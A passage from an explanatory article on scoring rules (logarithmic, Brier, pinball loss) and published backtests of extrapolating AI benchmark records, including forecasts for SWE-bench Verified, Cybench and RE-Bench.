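The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so higher is better. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the logarithmic score is −4.6, compared with −2.3 for a forecast of 10%. The corresponding Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81, are much closer together. Nguyen and Fithian used both scores to compare estimates of METR's time horizons on tasks left out of the fitting.

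One can evaluate a forecast of the score itself with the pinball loss, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* as a proper scoring rule for quantiles. For a 90th-percentile forecast, the loss is 0.9 for each point the result is above the forecast and 0.1 for each point it is below. These weights are reversed for a 10th percentile, and both are 0.5 for a median.

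The table sums the losses for the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile of two forecasts from the example. The narrow forecast (40%, 62% and 80%) includes only ordinary progress, while the wide one (32%, 65% and 94%) includes the jump and the slowdown.

| Actual record | Loss of the narrow forecast | Loss of the wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (slowdown) | 27.0 | 22.7 |
| 62% (ordinary progress) | 4.0 | 7.7 |
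| 93% (jump) | 32.5 | 20.2 |

A narrow forecast scores better than a wide one in an ordinary year but much worse after a jump, so a forecaster needs results from many benchmarks to tell which is better overall. It also helps to score the persistence and linear forecasts on the same questions, since a good average score may only mean that the questions were easy.

### Published tests of extrapolation

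The best way to choose a method would be to backtest each one. This means fitting the method only to the records known at each of many past dates, then comparing its forecasts with later scores. There appears to be no adequate published backtest comparing persistence, linear and log-odds forecasts of leaderboard records one or two years ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues' backtest comes closest to testing forecasts this far ahead. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each method to the earlier groups and tested it on the next one. Predicting the best models' scores directly from release dates with an S-shaped curve gave a typical error of 12.5 points. Predicting a general measure of capability first, and then the scores from that measure, reduced the error to 8.2 points.

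The test covered only six benchmarks, and some of its periods were as short as two months. It also didn't include persistence or a straight line through the scores, so it can't show whether either would have done better. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge having little evidence about longer periods.

Their own forecasts for January 2026 are another small test. The table's starting scores and outcomes come from AI Digest's 2025 survey.

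| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for January 2026 | Record at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

All three forecasts beat persistence, but two were much too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method didn't account for reasoning models, and in their RE-Bench forecast they assumed little effort to get the best out of each model. They expected the RE-Bench record to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The record reached 1 about a year early, but still within the interval.

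In another backtest, Zhang and colleagues estimated the highest scores that models normally reach with a given amount of training compute, then checked the estimates against models released over the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the estimated limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult MATH problems, the limit kept rising. They deliberately tested only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they did not test extrapolation to larger models.

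Thomas and colleagues compared persistence with linear extrapolation for fixed models as the test questions changed. Across 19 models and 12 datasets, persistence reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. On monthly data, linear extrapolation and the other time-series methods did better still. These results may not apply to record scores, because a fixed model's score can fall as well as rise and no new model can replace it.

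A useful backtest of records would need benchmarks chosen without looking at how their scores developed. Otherwise it would probably contain too many famous jumps. It would also need the date each result became public, because a score that someone added to a leaderboard months later might not have been available to a forecaster at the time.
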